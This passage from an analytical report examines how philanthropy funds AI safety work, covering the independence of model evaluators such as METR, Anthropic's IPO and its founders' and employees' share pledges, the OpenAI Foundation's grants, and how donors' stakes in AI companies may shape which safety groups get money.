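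Donations help these organisations check AI companies without being paid by them. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies or made at their direction. It does, however, use significant free access to the companies' models. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. Without donations, both would probably have to charge companies, rely on governments or do much less.

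### What donors cannot provide

Donors can pay evaluators' salaries, but they cannot make a company give the evaluators access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its government supervisors away. METR could not prevent the withdrawal, though it could explain what had happened, and Anthropic would get bad publicity.

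METR is also small for the work it has taken on. Its website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, so six people at Anthropic are a large share of its capacity, and it also has to do the OpenAI assessments. The 25 include Ryan Greenblatt, whom Bergal's essay described as Redwood's chief scientist, so the two organisations that OpenAI called in after the incident draw on some of the same people.

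METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares Constellation's workspace with company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Donors helped create these ties by paying for fellowships and offices where people from companies and nonprofits meet. Cutting the ties would make it harder for evaluators to find mentors and recruits. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses conflicts that it cannot remove.

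Staff also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had previously worked at bodies that test its models: Mikita Balesni at Apollo and Tomek Korbak at the UK institute. METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI. Such people bring useful knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help somewhat. But they don't address the difference in pay, so donors will probably have to keep training evaluators to replace those who leave.

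Starting independent evaluators and keeping them independent is therefore still mostly the job of philanthropy. A donor's money is most likely to be decisive for a new organisation like Apollo in 2023, which had no track record and nothing to sell. It is somewhat less likely to be decisive for METR, which governments already help to fund and could fund much more generously. These organisations and the government institutes now share the work of testing. A law that required outside assessments and guaranteed evaluators access could shift much of the remaining cost to the companies, for instance through a levy that a regulator collected and distributed. Without such a law, donors are funding evaluators whose access depends on the companies they evaluate.

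## Philanthropic money that comes from AI companies

Independent evaluators need AI companies' permission to examine unreleased models. They and others doing independent safety work may soon also get much of their money from these companies, as founders and employees donate their shares.

A large part of the philanthropic money so far has come from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They contributed most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving had given away by September 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a side project run by students linked to Stanford. The project became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows.

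Coefficient Giving did not cut its funding when companies and governments began hiring. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, the year Anthropic's fellowship started. Its technical safety team increased its grants from $46 million to $157 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million in a single field-building grant.

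The organisation as a whole was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 total, but much of the increase was for other causes. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, to $1 billion. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its debut valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

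Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The pledge has roughly tripled in value, although nobody has promised a larger share.

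Employees may also give away a lot. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, although buyers reportedly struggled to find people willing to sell. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

When employees donate shares, Anthropic adds some of its own stock. Bradley Olson's 2026 Axios article *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* reports that about half the staff take part in donation matching and that early hires could get three dollars for every dollar they gave. On those terms, an early employee who gave shares worth $100,000 would direct $400,000 to charity. According to Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, the other shareholders bear the cost of the match, which Anthropic reported to prospective investors as a non-cash expense.

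In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, the initial 5% is worth $75 billion. But Anthropic intends to keep paying for safety research from inside the company, and its examples of what the fund might do are large gifts to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI.

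The fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The fund accounts for 5% and the founders' pledge for about 7.5%. The remaining 7.5%, or around $110 billion, presumably consists of employees' pledges and the company's matching stock. If so, other employees will direct about as much money as the founders.

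These are promises, and rich people often take a long time to keep them. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

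### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has even more money on paper. Its OpenAI shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year. The first $40.5 million after its reorganisation went to more than 200 nonprofits of many kinds, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*.

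The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its name for society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said in 2026 that the foundation expected to invest more than $1 billion over the next year across several programmes. It was completing more than $130 million in resilience grants for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

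Only the third of those subjects is AI safety as this report uses the term, though the first two overlap with it. For AI safety, Zaremba wants independent institutions that evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking them, and more alignment research. He does not mention training researchers, but new institutions would give them somewhere to work. In October, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 community organisations. The money will help local charities, arts groups and newsrooms explore uses of AI, which is reasonable to fund but is not safety research.

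### How much has reached AI safety

Very little of the new money has demonstrably reached AI safety yet:

| Source | Size | Who decides | What has gone to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's two AI teams named above | More than $300 million in 2025 | Its grantmakers | Nearly all of it |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion pledged | Each founder | No published total |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching | Perhaps $110 billion pledged | Each employee | No published total |
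| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion in shares | Not disclosed in October 2026 | No recipients named in October 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion committed | The foundation | Part of $130 million in resilience grants |

If the OpenAI Foundation divided the $130 million equally among its four subjects, model safety would get about $33 million, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving's two teams gave in 2025.

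Gifts from Anthropic's employees are harder to trace. Some go through donor-advised funds, accounts in which people deposit shares, take the tax deduction and choose charities later. These funds do not have to reveal whose account paid for a grant. Some employees have probably been giving to safety groups for years. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2025, but that figure covers all its causes, including global health, for which it has raised a good deal of outside money.

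Berger expects much more. He told Smith that AI wealth could add something like $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI both list on the stock market and the new donors spend 10% of their assets each year. He used a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that the listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. American charities received $617 billion in 2025 (Childress, 2026, *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025*), so another $40 billion would be an increase of about 6%.

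Anthropic has now listed, but the 10% looks optimistic. The OpenAI Foundation's planned $1 billion is only 0.6% of the assets it held at the end of 2025. Most of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, but AI safety is such a small field that a tiny share would transform it. If 1% of Berger's $40 billion a year went to field-building, it would provide $400 million a year, well over twice what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave in 2025.

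### When a donor works for the company

In 2027, a nonprofit could pay a MATS fellow's stipend out of donated Anthropic shares, most of which came from the company's matching programme. It is not obvious whether this would be philanthropy or company support. Anthropic's own fellowship is more clearly company support, because the company pays for it and runs it.

The source of the money makes little difference to whether a fellow would have entered the field anyway. The source matters more for evaluators, since Anthropic says they must not depend on the company financially. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's latest safety policy, has acknowledged that its employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company. If Anthropic matched those donations, such a nonprofit would receive money from the company as well as from its staff.

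Nonprofits differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their employees. METR refuses money from frontier companies' employees, which is unusually strict. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI capabilities, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policies on gifts from such companies' employees, according to Transformer.

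Even Coefficient Giving's money is linked to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. But if that nonprofit later sells the shares to make grants, its budget will depend on Anthropic's value.

### Would these donors favour their employer?

Companies most directly influence what researchers study by employing them. Donors have less direct influence. Anthropic employees' gifts can suit the company without anyone there telling them which charities to support, because people who believe that building frontier AI is reckless are less likely to join Anthropic and more likely to leave. Those who stay share many friends and advisers. In early 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from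 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

Donors who work at Anthropic also own shares in it. Even those who intend to give everything away have a reason to want a high share price, because it means more money for charity. A group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful models threatens that price. Funding a group that tests models or improves alignment is much easier to combine with working at Anthropic, and the group's work may make the company look responsible.

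The effect on funding could be large. Suppose that 30% of people who care about AI safety want companies to stop training more powerful models, but only 5% of Anthropic's staff do. If each group gives according to its views, and Anthropic's staff provide 80% of the money, the share of funding that supports stopping falls from 30% to 10%. These figures are invented, but such a fall could happen without any pressure from the company or dishonesty from the donors.

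Transformer said groups such as PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to get much of the Anthropic money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of turning her group down because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The accusation is hard to assess because a funder might also reject a campaign it doubts will work. Groups that take the money could lose credibility with the public even if their donors never influence them. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that critics could portray them as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders.

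One reply is that employees disagree with each other. Several, for example, signed the statement against superintelligence. Berger calls Anthropic's donors a "bunch of individuals" and says he has basically no idea what they will do. Employees' political giving is weaker evidence of independence. They gave about $400,000 to candidates who support AI safety rules, but Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs some of the same candidates.

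Disagreement among donors helps most if they decide separately. If 5% of donors want to fund a campaign for a pause, the campaign gets some money when donors choose for themselves, but may get none when all donors leave the choice to one adviser who holds the majority view. The total amount donated also matters. In the example above, if donations grew tenfold while the share that supported stopping fell to a third of its earlier level, groups that want companies to stop would still have more than three times as much money as before, though they would be a much smaller part of the field.

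Many employees give with the help of advisers and older funders. Coefficient Giving runs funds open to people who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy also advises donors. Experienced grantmakers can direct money to critics a busy engineer has never heard of. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it has less personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

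But the advisers belong to the same social and professional circles. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Carlsmith went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Advisers who hope for further donations also have some reason not to offend current donors. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it holds a concentrated share of AI safety funding and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots, which will not happen if Anthropic's employees simply give it their money.

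Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Its article repeated Elmore's accusation and discussed the risk of groupthink at length, so dependence on a funder doesn't prevent all criticism.

Other donors and governments provide a further check. The Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the British government can all fund work that Anthropic's staff dislike. The OpenAI Foundation might be willing to fund scrutiny of Anthropic, and Anthropic's employees might be willing to fund scrutiny of OpenAI, but neither would be a good sole funder for a campaign against the whole industry. Governments have money but, as Berger points out, have struggled to retain staff at their AI institutes.

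Funders could also divide the work. If Anthropic's employees paid for introductory courses and fellowships, donors without AI shares could move their own money to evaluators and critics, which would be a useful form of funging. The employees would still have some influence, because fellowships affect what people study, but a donor's financial stake in AI is less of a problem for an introductory course than for an evaluator.

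### If AI shares fall

Company hiring and AI donations could fall at the same time. Stan calls outside scrutiny of frontier AI a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations because its funding rises and falls with them. If Anthropic's share price halved, its founders would lose half of their $112 billion. Jon Bergdoll, who works on the annual survey of American giving, says markets have become steadily better at predicting donations, and he expects unpredictable markets to make giving less predictable too.

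In a slump, donations would probably fall first. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By the earlier estimates, a cohort of 45 fellows costs it about $6 million, which it could afford in almost any downturn. But it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If customers spent less than it expected, Anthropic would have to cut spending somewhere, possibly on safety. OpenAI closed safety teams without any such crisis.

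This shared risk weakens the case for keeping a programme open as insurance. In the earlier example, a one in five chance that companies would stop recruiting beginners raised a programme's expected V from 21 to about 26, provided the programme survived. If its donors' money disappears at the same moment, the programme closes when it is most needed, and its expected V is 0.8 × 21, or about 17, more than a third lower. Even 26 may be too high, since a slump severe enough to end company fellowships would probably also leave graduates with fewer jobs.

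Donors can guard against a fall in share prices by selling early and holding a few years' budget in cash or bonds. They might lose out if prices kept rising, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell much before spring. Programmes can protect themselves by building reserves and finding funders whose wealth does not depend on AI. Moskovitz's fortune may be less of a hedge than it seems, because it came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also trains AI models.

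In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed because of fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Effective altruist groups lost grants that his Future Fund had promised, and some had to return money they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not have to be returned if the AI industry collapsed. A charity that had spent only what it had received would therefore be much better off than one that had hired staff relying on a pledge.

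### When money is plentiful and good projects are scarce

A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that Anthropic's donors make training more valuable. Once money is plentiful, the field is short of good people and projects to fund, and field-building produces both. The reader thought training should start as soon as possible because it takes time to have an effect. Without more trained people, extra money mostly raises pay, as Romer argued about research subsidies.

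Pay is already a problem for Coefficient Giving because some people it wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at AI companies. It is considering raising its own salaries and expects to help other safety organisations raise theirs. Higher pay may keep good people at nonprofits, but it also means that doubling donations will fund less than twice as much work.

The value of training and the value of one more donor can move in opposite directions. Donations create jobs for graduates, as company hiring did in the earlier example, where that raised V from 21 to 34.5. But a good programme will also find it easier to replace any donor who leaves. Suppose that when money is scarce, there is a 20% chance that someone else would have paid, and the other funder's next-best project is 80% as valuable. When money is plentiful, the chance rises to 80%, and the next-best project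 is only 30% as valuable because funders have already paid for the better ones. The earlier formula, V × (1 − f + f·r), gives:

| Funding | V | Chance of another funder (f) | Relative value of its next-best project (r) | What the donor adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 21 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20.2 |
| Plentiful | 34.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 15.2 |

The programme has become almost two thirds more valuable, while the donor's contribution to it has fallen by a quarter. This is likely to happen to a popular fellowship such as MATS if Anthropic's employees give generously, because many of them know the fellowship and have worked with its alumni.

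Kaufman concludes that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's money is worth more now than it will be next year. For AI safety, that favours giving before Anthropic's employees can donate most of their shares in spring 2027. The argument is strongest for programmes that could use the money to train mentors or help found organisations by then, and weak for programmes that would save it.

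New organisations need more than money. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money well is hard and not "an automatic step". The charity GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is preparing for larger donations by securing a supply of mobile phones, which recipients need to receive the money. A shortage of research supervisors takes longer to fix, because becoming a supervisor can take years.

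Berger says many of Coefficient Giving's best grants came about only after its staff recruited a founder or, in effect, incubated an organisation. Such a grant can be far better than the usual options, but at first it takes much more of a grantmaker's time per dollar. Requests for larger grants from existing organisations take up the same time. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was willing to let its AI giving grow more slowly if that gave its staff time to start organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028.
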